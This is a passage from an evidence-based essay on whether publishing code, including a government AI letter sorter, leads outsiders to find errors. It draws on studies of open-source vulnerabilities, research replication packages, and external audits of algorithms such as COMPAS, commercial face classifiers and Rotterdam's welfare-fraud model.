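The lifetimes follow the same falling curve as Anderson's model of bug discovery. An average of 4.1 years means that a given vulnerability has about a 2% chance of being found and fixed each month. Half were fixed within about three years, but one in ten lasted more than nine and a half. Many vulnerabilities therefore took years to find and fix, even in some of the world's most widely used open-source programs.

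The data leave out many of the quickest discoveries. A flaw that a developer or an automatic tool catches before release often never gets a number in the public databases. A program called syzkaller, which feeds the Linux kernel odd inputs to make it fail, has led to more than 3,000 fixes, most of them unnumbered. Yet such tools had no visible effect on the lifetimes of the numbered vulnerabilities in Linux, partly because they kept finding very old ones. Two of the five longest-lived vulnerabilities with known starting dates were in the code for USB devices, and syzkaller found both after more than 13 years.

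Chromium's vulnerabilities may have short lifetimes partly because Google pays engineers to work on the browser and rewards outsiders who report security flaws. Chromium's fairly young code may also contribute, since Alexopoulos and colleagues found that vulnerabilities last longer in projects with older code. A flaw can't be older than the code that contains it, so the researchers warn against ranking projects by lifetime alone. In the projects they checked, though, vulnerable code was on average younger when it was fixed than the rest of the code, which suggests that searching for vulnerabilities does some good.

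### More people or better ones?

If Raymond is right, the files that the most people work on should have the fewest vulnerabilities. Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams tested this in 2009 on the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. They found that a file changed by at least nine developers was 16 times as likely to contain a vulnerability as a file changed by fewer. They suggested that there might be "too many cooks in the kitchen". A year later they added PHP and Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic. In all three projects, files that six or more developers had changed were at least four times more likely to be vulnerable.

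This sounds like the reverse of Linus's Law, but the researchers counted the people who changed a file and had no record of those who only read it. Meneely's 2011 dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, reports that 44% of the kernel files with nine or more developers had a vulnerability, against 3% of the others. However, those files made up less than a tenth of all vulnerable files, so having many developers can't explain most of the problem. Vulnerable files had also been changed 14 times on average, compared with 4 for the rest. Each change can introduce a mistake, and attackers and researchers may also look hardest at the files that change most often.

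One result in the same work supported Raymond's view. Files were more likely to be vulnerable when separate groups of developers had changed them without otherwise working together. Meneely took this as a sign that different perspectives help when people combine them.

A 2014 study by Meneely and seven colleagues gets closer to the question because it counted reviewers. It analyzed 159,254 reviews in which Chromium developers read and commented on each other's changes, along with 667 vulnerabilities discovered after release. According to the abstract in RIT's list, files with more reviewers were more likely to have a vulnerability that the reviews had missed, even after the researchers accounted for file size. Missed vulnerabilities were also more likely when reviewers didn't know each other's work, and less likely when reviewers had previously taken part in reviews that fixed vulnerabilities.

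The extra reviewers probably didn't cause the vulnerabilities. Developers may ask more people to check difficult code, and the difficulty would then explain both the number of reviewers and the vulnerabilities. People in a large group may also read less carefully because they expect someone else to catch the mistakes. The result on experience could also have another explanation, since experienced reviewers may choose which files they look at. Even so, it fits what Torvalds said about finding problems. A reviewer who has seen how a vulnerability works knows what to look for, and a second reader without that experience may add very little.

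Experienced reviewers still miss many security defects. In *A Security Perspective on Code Review*, di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli (2016) examined 114 security issues that Chromium's reviews had identified and 71 that they had missed. They chose these cases for close study, so the counts can't be used to calculate a success rate. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) studied Chromium OS, Google's operating system for laptops, where review is mandatory. They describe peer review as effective at identifying vulnerabilities, but began their study because reviewers were missing many of them.

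All of these reviewers took part in a project's own review process. A stranger who finds a government's code online has no colleague waiting for an answer and may never have seen that kind of program before.

### Open against closed

None of this shows whether closed software does better or worse. Early figures seemed to favor Linux. Delio (2004) reported in *Wired* that five Stanford researchers had spent four years analyzing the kernel and found 985 bugs in 5.7 million lines of code. Their project became Coverity, a company that sells software for finding mistakes in code. FCW's *Linux scores high marks for security* (2005) says that Coverity scanned the kernel again after it had grown to more than 6 million lines. The total number of bugs had stayed the same, and the core of the kernel had fewer potentially serious ones.

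Coverity said that commercial software of similar size could have as many as 171,000 bugs. That is 30 per thousand lines, a rule of thumb for all the bugs in a typical commercial program. The Linux figure counted only the bugs that one tool had flagged, so the two numbers aren't comparable. The scans do support Raymond in another way, because the kernel's public source let the Stanford researchers examine it for years with a technique that its developers didn't have.

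Schryen (2011), in *Is Open Source Security a Myth*, made a more careful comparison of eight open-source and nine closed-source products. He compared programs that do the same job, such as Firefox and Internet Explorer. He collected their published vulnerabilities from the US government's database and searched vendors' websites for patches.

| Median across products | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
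| Typical severity, out of 10 | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| Share of vulnerabilities rated highly severe | 30% | 46% |
| Share with no patch by the end of February 2009 | 18% | 30% |

Schryen concluded that open and closed products did not differ significantly. In 12 of the 17 products, people disclosed vulnerabilities at a steady rate, and the other five included both kinds. Patching depended more on the vendor, and sometimes on the product, than on whether the source was open. Microsoft had left 4% of the vulnerabilities in Office 2003 unpatched, but 66% of those in Internet Explorer 7. No open product had more than about 26% unpatched, so openness may at least have prevented the most extreme neglect.

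However, all three rows of the table favor open source, and 17 products are too few to rule out a real difference. Schryen calculated that a gap this large in the share of highly severe vulnerabilities would arise by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance. He gives no such test for patching.

Schryen's study also can't show which kind of software gets its errors found sooner. He knew roughly when each vulnerability became public, but not when it was introduced. The database's dates weren't reliable enough for him to measure even the time between disclosure and patch. He mentions the 2.6 years in OpenBSD as apparent evidence against Raymond, but that is slow only if flaws in closed systems are found faster, and he had no lifetimes for those. Outsiders can date a flaw in Linux because the history of every line is public, but they can't easily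 do the same for Windows because Microsoft keeps its code history private.

Later work is larger but also lacks a closed system for comparison. In *Who Writes the Bugs*, a post on Pebblebed's company blog, Qu (2026) analyzed 125,000 flaws in the Linux kernel and found that organizations often fix each other's mistakes. Red Hat, for example, fixed more than 420 bugs that came from Intel, which would have been much harder if the code were closed. But Red Hat sells products built on Linux and pays people to work on it, so it had a strong business reason to look for bugs.

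### Heartbleed

OpenSSL, which had one of the longest average lifetimes in the table, is free software that encrypts traffic between browsers and websites. By 2014, a large share of the world's secure web servers depended on it. On the last day of 2011, the project had accepted a feature called the heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back.

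The new code never compared a message's stated length with its actual length. An attacker could send a single byte, claim it was 64,000 bytes long, and receive whatever was next to it in the server's memory. That might include passwords or the secret key that proved the server's identity. Robin Seggelmann, who wrote the code, missed the problem, and so did the OpenSSL developer who reviewed it.

The Heartbleed bug was in a feature that OpenSSL released in March 2012. Anyone could read the code, but nobody reported the bug for two years. Then Neel Mehta, a security researcher at Google, and engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found it independently within days of each other. Mehta was reading OpenSSL's source line by line, while the Codenomicon engineers were improving a product that tests software from the outside. OpenSSL published a fix on April 7, 2014.

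Mehta needed the public source code to find the bug, but Codenomicon needed only a running copy of the program. Both discoveries were made by professionals whose employers paid them to look for such flaws. The bug was shallow in Raymond's terms, since a few lines fixed it and an expert who read that part of the code with security in mind could see what was missing. Yet for two years no such expert seems to have looked at it, except perhaps attackers who kept quiet.

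Few people reviewed OpenSSL's code because hardly anyone paid for the work. Steve Marquess, who handled the project's finances, wrote after the disclosure that OpenSSL usually received about $2,000 a year in donations. It had one full-time developer. Some of the richest companies in the world relied on the software, and each could assume that somebody else had checked it. Automatic checking might not have helped, since Coverity's scanner, the kind of tool that had rated Linux highly, could not detect Heartbleed until the company adjusted it afterward.

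Heartbleed also spent only about 27 months in OpenSSL's code, less than a third of the average for the project's vulnerabilities. It became notorious because of the damage it could do, and most of the vulnerabilities that lasted far longer never became widely known.

### Paying people to look

OpenBSD's developers audited their code extensively for security flaws before the first version that Ozment and Schechter studied, and repaired numerous vulnerabilities without reporting them. The study doesn't count those repairs, so it understates what the audit achieved. It also shows the limits of an audit, since people later found 87 more vulnerabilities in code that included what the developers had just checked. *Experiences Enhancing Open Source Security in the POSSE Project* (2005) describes an attempt to spread the same methods to other open-source systems, on the view that publishing the source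 was not enough to get it examined.

OpenSSL also had a paid security review in 2002. The review, funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, found several serious flaws in code that had been public for years. It could not have caught Heartbleed, because Seggelmann wrote the heartbeat feature nine years later. After Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation persuaded companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon to fund neglected projects. The money paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers, who could review new code as it arrived, which is not possible with a single audit.

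The benefit of such funding is difficult to measure. When a new team fixes ten-year-old flaws, the average lifetime of the vulnerabilities fixed that year rises, so the project looks worse even as it improves. Nobody has randomly assigned paid reviewers to some open-source projects and not others. Pebblebed's post suggests that bugs would also be found sooner if developers maintained their own code for longer, but its evidence is a correlation in one project.

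On this evidence, publishing code did not by itself give people a reason to examine it. It allowed the Stanford researchers, Mehta and Red Hat's engineers to find or fix errors in code that others had written, but attackers could read the same code. Flaws could remain for a decade in a file that nobody's job, product or research project led them to read. Paid and organized review added people with the right experience and assigned them to code that volunteers had ignored.

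If a benefits office published its letter sorter, outsiders would be less likely to find errors in it than they were in OpenSSL in 2012, because few of them would run the program and no company's business would depend on it. To find errors sooner, the office would probably have to pay at least one experienced reader to review the sorter, and to review it again when the prompt or the model changes.

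## What have checks of published research code found?

Research code resembles a benefits office's letter sorter more than OpenSSL does, because a small team writes it for one purpose and hardly anyone else runs it afterward. Many economics and political science journals now require authors to post a replication package, the data and code behind an article, for anyone to download. These packages show what happens to code that is public but has few users.

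*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2026) describes what organized teams found when they checked 110 studies, 79 in economics and 31 in political science, that twelve leading journals published in 2022 and 2023. Most of the teams formed at "replication games", one-day events at which three to five researchers from the same field work on an article together. Each team chose its article from a shortlist of around five about three weeks before the event. The teams then wrote reports, which the Institute for Replication, the project's organizer, sent to the original authors before making them public.

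The project tested computational reproducibility, which means getting a study's published results again from its own data and code. The teams succeeded about 85% of the time, including cases where they first had to install missing software or correct a file's location. But in 26 of the 110 studies they found coding errors that could have affected the conclusions. The serious errors included a very large number of duplicated observations in one study. Other studies mislabeled who had received the treatment being studied or used a different statistical model from the one in the article. Peer reviewers had approved all of these articles, though reviewers rarely see the code.

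### Reproducible and wrong

A result can reproduce perfectly and still be wrong, because running faulty code again repeats the fault. Suppose that researchers survey 500 people about a training program and that a mistake in combining two files lists each person four times. The program now has 2,000 rows. The average effect stays the same, since every person counts four times as much, but the estimate looks far more certain than it is. Researchers judge certainty with a t-statistic:

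t = effect / (s / √n)

Here s measures how much people differ from each other, and n is the number of rows. Multiplying n by four doubles t, so a t-statistic of 1.2 becomes 2.4, which is above the usual cutoff of 1.96 for statistical significance. Anyone who downloads the package and runs it will also get 2.4.

To catch this mistake, someone has to count the rows, read the code that combines the files or rewrite the analysis independently. Some of the teams rewrote analyses, either in different software or without looking at the original code. In 23 such attempts, they found major differences from the published results in three studies and minor ones in ten.

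The same applies to an AI pipeline. If an outsider runs the letter sorter's published code and gets the same labels as the office, the code works as published, but the prompt may still leave "vulnerable" undefined.

### What it took to find the errors

Teams spent an average of 13 active days on a study, but about 8% worked for more than 100 days, usually because they had found major errors or were corresponding with the original authors. Nearly half of the participants were graduate students, but most were competent programmers and more than half had made a replication package of their own.

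Besides rerunning the code, the teams tested whether results were robust, meaning that they survived other reasonable choices, such as dropping outliers. Of the results that were originally statistically significant, 72% stayed significant and in the same direction. Teams with more coding experience found lower robustness rates. Experienced researchers were less likely to choose an article because they doubted it, so deliberately picking weaker studies doesn't seem to explain the difference. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that experienced researchers notice clues that an untrained eye would miss. The finding concerns robustness, so it doesn't directly show that experienced teams found more coding errors, but it fits the evidence from Chromium that reviewers with relevant experience miss less.

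Brodeur and colleagues think the true share of studies with coding errors is above 25%. Teams probably missed some errors, and many packages leave out the raw data or the code that cleaned it, so teams couldn't see mistakes made at that stage. IZA, a labor economics institute that released an early version of the study, reports that missing raw data hindered robustness checks for 19% of teams. The project also favored articles with public data in journals that enforce their sharing rules, so the 110 studies were not a random sample, and authors elsewhere may be less careful.

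Anyone could have downloaded these packages and found the same errors, but the project gave people a date, a shortlist, a partner to work with and a place to report their findings. About 95% of the original authors replied to the institute, and disagreements remained over only 23% of the articles. Reports of AI flaws often get a much worse reception. The teams had finished their reports by early 2024, so they found most of these errors within about two years of publication.

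### How often anyone looks

Published checks are rare without that kind of organization. In *Do Economists Replicate?*, Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2023) searched the top 50 economics journals for articles that directly challenged an earlier empirical study and named it in the title or abstract. They found 259 among the 29,682 articles published from 2010 to 2020, or 0.9%. Many of those would have used new data or methods, so even fewer checked posted code.

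Ankel-Peters and colleagues also discuss a 2017 review by Berry and colleagues, who followed up all 70 articles in one 2010 volume of the *American Economic Review*. By then the journal had required authors to post data and code for five years. The reviewers counted 60% of the articles as replicated in a broad sense that included later studies of similar questions in other countries. They found no published paper that had simply repeated an article's analysis on the same data.

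These counts leave out private checks. A student who reruns an article's code and finds nothing wrong has little to publish, and one who finds a small mistake may just email the author. People have surely opened more than 1% of the packages, but nobody knows how many more.

Hinz and Zigova (2025) come closer to measuring the effect of publication itself. In *Replications and Research Data*, they worked out when 85 of the top 110 journals in economics, business and finance had adopted a data-sharing policy. They then compared the change in the number of replicated articles after each policy with the trend at other journals. On average, a policy led to one more replicated article per journal every five years. By comparison, the 50 journals that Ankel-Peters and colleagues searched each published about 54 articles a year, or 270 in five years.

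The effect was much larger at journals that already drew more attention. At the top five journals, a sharing policy brought almost seven more replicated articles every five years. Lower-ranked journals saw an increase only if they made sharing mandatory. The policies weren't randomly assigned, and a journal that adopts one may also become more willing to publish criticism. Replications also don't always find errors. Still, the pattern suggests that publishing an AI system's code would attract some readers if the system is prominent, but might attract none if it is obscure.

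One reason for the shortage is that checking other people's work does little for a researcher's career. In *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2023) asked former editors of the *American Economic Review* why the journal now publishes fewer comments (short papers that challenge an earlier article). Orley Ashenfelter thought comments earned fewer "points" than other publications in tenure decisions. Robert Moffitt mentioned that a critical comment tends to bring months of argument with the original authors.

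The comments that did appear often came late. From 2010 to 2020, the journal published 56 comments on 53 original articles, at least 40 of which had been in print for around three years or more when the comment appeared. One 1990 article on taxes and birth rates drew its comment in 2011. These delays are a poor measure of how long errors last in public code, because only a few comments concerned coding errors, some of the articles predated the rule on posting code, and comments take time to write and publish.

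Most later researchers ignored the comments. Since publication, the comments had averaged about seven citations a year, while the articles they criticized had averaged 74. Citations of most of the original articles kept rising, even when Ankel-Peters and colleagues judged that nobody should cite the article without the comment.

The most drastic correction a journal can make is to retract, or withdraw, an article. In *Slaying the Undead*, Joëts and Mignon (2025) examined 25,480 retracted articles from all fields and found that half had stood for at least 640 days before retraction, with an average of 1,045 days, or nearly three years. These figures include plagiarism and fraud as well as honest mistakes, and they leave out bad articles that no journal has retracted. Joëts and Mignon conclude that more open data would do the most to shorten the influence of such articles, but they base that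 ranking on a mathematical model of editorial policies, not on a comparison of journals that tried them.

### Does the code even run?

Much published research code fails when someone tries to run it. In 2022 Ana Trisovic and three colleagues reported the results of automatically running more than 9,000 files written in R, a statistics language, that researchers had posted on the Harvard Dataverse archive between 2010 and 2020. They found that 74% of the files stopped with an error. After a program fixed common problems, such as references to folders on the researcher's own computer, 56% still failed.

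Jupyter notebooks, documents that combine code with its results, have done worse. In a 2019 study of notebooks from the code-sharing site GitHub, João Felipe Pimentel and colleagues found that most of those they ran failed. In a 2024 study, Sheeba Samuel and Daniel Mietchen examined notebooks linked to biomedical articles. They managed to install the required software for 10,388 notebooks, of which 1,203 ran without errors and 879 gave results identical to the originals.

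People do better than automatic tests because they can fix small problems as they go. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 600 papers from 62 journals and obtained both data and code for only 20% of them. When they had both, they could reproduce most results. Chang and Li's older test, *Is Economics Research Replicable?*, had a lower success rate, partly because they could get complete files for only 40 of its 67 papers.

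| Who checked | What they ran | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pimentel and colleagues | Notebooks on GitHub, automatically | 24% ran without errors; 4% gave the same results |
| Trisovic and colleagues | R files from 2010–2020, automatically | 26% ran at first; 44% after automatic repairs |
| Chang and Li | 67 macroeconomics papers, by hand | 33% gave the main findings without the authors' help |
| Miske and colleagues | Papers from 2009–2018 with data and code, by hand | 75% gave exactly the published figures |
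| Brodeur and colleagues | 110 studies from 2022–2023, by hand | About 85% reproduced |

The rows measure different things, so they don't prove that research code has improved. However, Brodeur and colleagues found separately that sharing has improved. In random samples from their 12 journals, the share of articles with a replication package rose from 59% in 2014 to nearly 90% in 2021–2023.

Having the code seems to matter a great deal. When Miske and colleagues had an author's data but no code, they wrote their own from the description in the paper and exactly reproduced only 43% of the papers. When they also had to rebuild the data from its original sources, they exactly reproduced 11%. Papers with missing code may have been sloppier, which would partly explain these low rates. But a written method can also leave out choices that are in the code, and a reader who gets a different number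 can't tell whether the author made a mistake or the description was incomplete.

Unchanged code can also stop reproducing its original results. One of Brodeur's teams reran a study in a newer version of R, which generates random numbers differently by default, and about half of the main claims no longer held. An AI pipeline that runs on a vendor's model has a similar weakness. If the office doesn't record the exact model version, or the vendor withdraws it, outsiders may be unable to recreate the mistake they want to report, even with the full code and prompt.

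### A spreadsheet and an epidemic model

The best-known coding error in economics came to light only after Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff shared a file that had not been public. In 2010 they reported that growth fell sharply, to an average of −0.1% a year, in countries whose public debt exceeded 90% of their annual output. Politicians in Europe and the United States cited the work to argue for cutting spending.

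Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce the result for a class and couldn't. Reinhart and Rogoff had published their debt data, but not the spreadsheet they used to calculate the averages. In 2013 they sent it to Herndon, who saw that one formula stopped five rows too early and left out five countries. With his professors Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, he recalculated the average as 2.2%.

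The formula itself accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of the difference. The rest came mainly from missing years of data and from the way Reinhart and Rogoff weighted countries. For example, New Zealand had one year in the high-debt group, with growth of −7.6%, while Britain had 19 years, with average growth of 2.4%. Counting each country equally gives an average of −2.6% for the two. Counting each year equally gives:

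(−7.6 + 19 × 2.4) / 20 = 1.9%

Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error but defended their weighting. One long slump arguably shouldn't count 19 times as much as a short one, so the disagreement was partly about method. After the corrections, growth was still lower in the high-debt group, but the sudden collapse had disappeared.

Publishing the spreadsheet in 2010 could well have exposed the bad formula sooner, because the result was famous, economists who disliked it had good reason to check it, and the mistake was obvious to someone who clicked on the right cell. Lack of access was the main obstacle here, whereas most replication packages are available but few people read them. Private access was enough for Herndon, who got the file when Reinhart and Rogoff answered his email three years after the article appeared.

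Many people read the code for CovidSim, a simulation of how COVID-19 would spread, after its release. In a report on March 16, 2020, Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London used the model to estimate that about 510,000 people in Great Britain could die if nobody did anything to slow the virus. The report influenced Britain's decision to lock down a week later. The team released the code in late April, after programmers from Microsoft and elsewhere helped tidy it.

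Software engineers criticized the original program for being a single file of about 15,000 lines, with little documentation and few tests. Critics also noticed that two runs could give different answers even with the same starting number for the model's random choices, which should have made them identical. Some called for the government to discard every result based on the model. But researchers normally average the results of many runs of such a model, so small differences between two runs need not change the conclusion. Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, ran the released code that May and closely reproduced the report's main results.

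His rerun didn't show that the forecast was right. In 2021 Wouter Edeling, Peter Coveney and colleagues used the public code to test how much the forecasts depended on the model's 940 input values. The results were most sensitive to 19 of them, and uncertainty in those inputs could grow by up to 300% in the output. This weakness was more important than the messy code, but measuring it required running the model thousands of times on supercomputers, not just reading the program.

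CovidSim also shows that early readers can raise false alarms. Readers can easily spot and mock ugly code, but judging its effect on a forecast takes knowledge of epidemics and a good deal of computing. A government that publishes an AI pipeline should expect complaints about ugly code as well as about errors that change the results, and it will need someone who can tell them apart. Reviews of CovidSim in May also came too late to inform a decision that ministers made in March.

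### Checking before publication

Journals can check code themselves instead of waiting for readers to do it. The American Economic Association appointed Lars Vilhuber as its first data editor in 2018. His team has since handled about 2,791 manuscripts and now checks around 400 articles a year, according to the association's *Impacts of AEA data editing*. It has written 4,470 reports, or about 1.6 per manuscript, so many authors had to fix something and resubmit their package. The association's *Data and Code Availability Policy* also requires authors to supply the programs that prepared their data, even when they can't release the raw data.

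Data editors seem good at getting complete packages from authors. In Brodeur and colleagues' study, much of the improvement in sharing at journals that introduced a data editor came within the first year. Checks before publication probably also explain part of the 85% success rate, since nine of the 12 journals had arranged for someone to run the code.

However, data editors don't look for coding errors. They check that the files are there, run the programs and compare the output with the article. The duplicated survey would pass, because the code and the article would both give 2.4. Most of the studies in which Brodeur's teams could find errors came from journals with these checks. Reinhart and Rogoff's article might get even less attention today, since it appeared in the association's *Papers and Proceedings*, whose articles receive only a cursory review.

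Authors might take more care when others will read their work, as Anderson suggests programmers do, but there is little evidence of this. Hinz and Zigova cite one study in which sharing policies reduced only the most extreme claims of statistical certainty, and another that found no effect on publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer striking results. Brodeur and colleagues found that sharing more of a study's raw data and cleaning code was not associated with more robust results. None of these studies counted coding errors, so authors may still have removed some before posting their files.

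Checking for such errors would take much more work. If the association gave each of its 400 articles the 13 days that Brodeur's teams spent, it would need 5,200 team-days a year, or about 24 teams working full time. That is probably an overestimate, because an active day isn't always a full one and the teams also tested robustness. AI agents might do part of the work. Even so, few journals could check everything they publish this way.

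A benefits office has only one letter sorter to check. Thirteen days of work by three or four experienced people is a small amount for a tool that will read thousands of letters a day. They could do it before launch under a confidentiality agreement, so the office wouldn't need to publish anything. Publication would then let other people look for what the first team missed, as Brodeur's teams did after the data editors finished.

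## What have outside audits of algorithms found, and what access did they need?

Journalists and researchers have found serious errors in algorithms without seeing any code. Some collected a system's past decisions and compared them with what happened afterward, while others sent a system questions and checked the answers. A few obtained the trained model and the data behind it. Their work helps show which errors outsiders can find in a secret system and which they can find only with the owner's files.

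*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes four kinds of access. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and look at the outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to different words, and white-box access gives all of them, including the weights. The fourth kind, outside-the-box access, covers source code, documentation, training data and the owner's own test results. An auditor can have this kind of access with or without access to the model.

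*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines the levels of access differently. It counts system prompts, logs and configuration as grey-box access, because an organization that rents a model from a vendor has these but not the weights. By that definition, a benefits office that published the code and prompt of its letter sorter would give the public much of its own access, but not the logs or the letters.

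### Inputs and outputs only

COMPAS is a commercial program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* tested it in Broward County, Florida, which used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Florida has strong open-records laws, and the sheriff's office gave the reporters the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters matched names and birth dates to public criminal records and checked who had been arrested again within two years. They had even less than black-box access, because they couldn't choose the inputs.

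They published the results in 2016. Among defendants who were not arrested again, 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (45%) had received a medium or high score, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%). Yet a medium or high score was about equally reliable for both groups, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants who received one were arrested again.

Equivant, the company that sells COMPAS, replied in its *Response to ProPublica* that the reporters had ignored a difference in base rates. A larger share of Black defendants than white defendants were arrested again, and that alone can produce unequal false-alarm rates. Suppose a score flags 70% of reoffenders and is right about 60% of the people it flags, whatever their race. In a group of 1,000 people of whom 500 reoffend, it flags 350 people correctly and 233 wrongly, so 47% of the 500 who don't reoffend are wrongly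 flagged. In a group of 1,000 of whom 400 reoffend, it flags 280 correctly and 187 wrongly, so 31% of the 600 who don't reoffend are wrongly flagged. Access to the source code could not have settled this dispute, which was largely about what kind of fairness a court should want.

Anyone with the code and a defendant's answers could have recalculated the score and checked whether it was right. The company told ProPublica the basics of its formula but kept the calculations secret. Researchers later tried to work out parts of the formula from the public data, and in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* they report that scores may often be miscomputed. They also dispute some of ProPublica's conclusions about how the formula treats race.

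COMPAS had been in use in Broward County since at least 2010, when researchers at Florida State University studied it. ProPublica's basic method dates to at least 2006, when Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army used the same kind of table on another risk score. He found a similar gap, with 42.7% of African Americans wrongly classified as high risk, compared with 27.7% of Caucasians. Finding the gap in Broward County required the scores and a reason to do the work, but not a new technique.

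ProPublica also published its data, so others could check its analysis. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had kept people with less than two years of follow-up if they had reoffended, but dropped them if they had not. This raised the apparent reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%, though it made little difference to the false-alarm rates. The data had been public for three years by then, and many researchers had used them.

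*Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify faces as male or female. The researchers ran 1,270 photographs of members of parliament through the programs, which misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The researchers didn't need the programs' code, but they did need a new set of photographs, because the standard sets mostly showed lighter-skinned people.

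Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5% at Microsoft, from 34.5% to 4.1% at Face++ and from 34.7% to 17.0% at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5%. The comparison suggests that public criticism pushed the named companies to improve, although five companies are too few to rule out other explanations. The companies could also correct their models without showing outsiders how.

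Black-box testing is easiest when the system is a public chatbot. New York City launched one for business owners in October 2023, and in March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that it was advising people to break the law. In an example repeated by Quartz, the bot said that landlords didn't have to accept tenants on rental assistance. Turning them away has been illegal since 2008, with some exceptions, and the city's own website said so. Anyone who knew the law could find this error without knowing anything about the software.

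The Markup published examples of wrong answers, which couldn't establish how often the bot was wrong but were enough to show that it was unsafe to rely on. Days later, Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot* that the city had decided to leave it online. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), the site now carried a warning not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. In January 2026, a new mayor announced that he would end the "unusable" bot, partly to save money (The Markup, *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*, 2026). Outsiders had found the problem within about five months of the launch, but the city took another 22 months to decide to shut the bot down.

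### How many cases a tester needs

The Markup could choose questions that seemed likely to cause trouble. A tester with no idea where the errors are has to pick cases at random, and rare errors then take a lot of testing. Suppose that the letter sorter mishandles 1 letter in 200. The chance that it handles a random letter correctly is 0.995, and the chance that it handles n random letters correctly is 0.995ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, that has to fall to 0.05:

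n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.995) ≈ 598

The tester therefore needs about 598 random letters. If the error affects 1 letter in 20, 59 letters are enough, but if it affects 1 in 10,000, the tester needs almost 30,000. A tool that reads 25,000 letters a day, as DWP's does, would make the 1-in-10,000 error two or three times a day.

These figures assume that the tester recognizes every error. A tester who notices only half would need about 1,197 letters to catch the 1-in-200 error. A single bad result also may not reveal its cause. If the sorter sends a housing letter to the wrong team, the fault could be in the model, the prompt or a table of addresses.

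Reading the code can reveal some errors much faster than testing. If one line makes the program drop everything after the tenth page, a reader can spot it in seconds and confirm it with a single eleven-page letter. Other examples are a reversed threshold and a rule that applies only to one postal district. Hundreds of random tests could miss all of these errors because the cases that trigger them are unusual.

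However, code can't show how often the model misreads a letter. To measure that, outsiders would need a large sample of correctly labeled letters, which they would have to get from the office or make up themselves. Made-up letters may be tidier than real letters from people in trouble.

### With the owner's records, model and code

Some errors show up only in an organization's internal records. US health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex conditions for extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had access to the risk scores one of these algorithms gave nearly 50,000 patients at one hospital, along with the patients' medical records and costs. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

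The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. Black patients had less access to care, so they tended to cost less than equally ill white patients, and the algorithm ranked them as healthier than they were. Black patients made up 17.7% of those who got extra help, and correcting the disparity would have raised their share to 46.5%.

The researchers didn't need the source code. A plain statement that the algorithm predicted cost could have led a doctor to ask whether cost was a fair measure of illness. But measuring the algorithm's harm required comparing its scores with patients' health records, which no hospital could publish. The algorithm was already affecting millions of patients by the time the study appeared.

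Reporters got much more in Rotterdam, which used a model from 2017 to 2021 to decide which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud (*Rotterdam risk score*). The nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023) spent two years seeking the training data, model file and code of any such system, and made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) explains that even in Rotterdam, officials released some of the key information by accident.

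With these files, Lighthouse and the magazine *WIRED* could rebuild the system and see how its scores changed when they changed a person's characteristics. Their story, republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, reports that the system discriminated by ethnicity and gender. They needed the model file because code alone shows how a model is trained but not what it learned.

Government-backed auditors had found fault with the system before the reporters did. According to the same story, Rotterdam paused the model in 2021 after the auditors warned that some of its data could lead to biased results and that people couldn't tell whether it had flagged them. The model had scored roughly 30,000 recipients. The reporters later measured the bias in far more detail, but the people affected had more to gain from the auditors' earlier, rougher warning.

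*Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, by van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, argues that anyone who examined the model's categories against the history of Dutch welfare could have identified its biases before the city used it. A published list of inputs would have been enough for that, because the inputs included gender and language skills. The list would not have shown how much each input affected the score, but readers could have asked why the city was using each one.

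Amsterdam's attempt to build a fairer model shows that a list of inputs can fail to reveal bias. The system, Smart Check, used 15 characteristics and left out gender, nationality and age, but it still gave biased results in testing. The city revised it and tried it on real welfare applications, then abandoned it because some biases remained, including one against women. Someone who checked only whether gender was an input would have missed that bias. The official Dutch Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, gives September 2023 as the end date.

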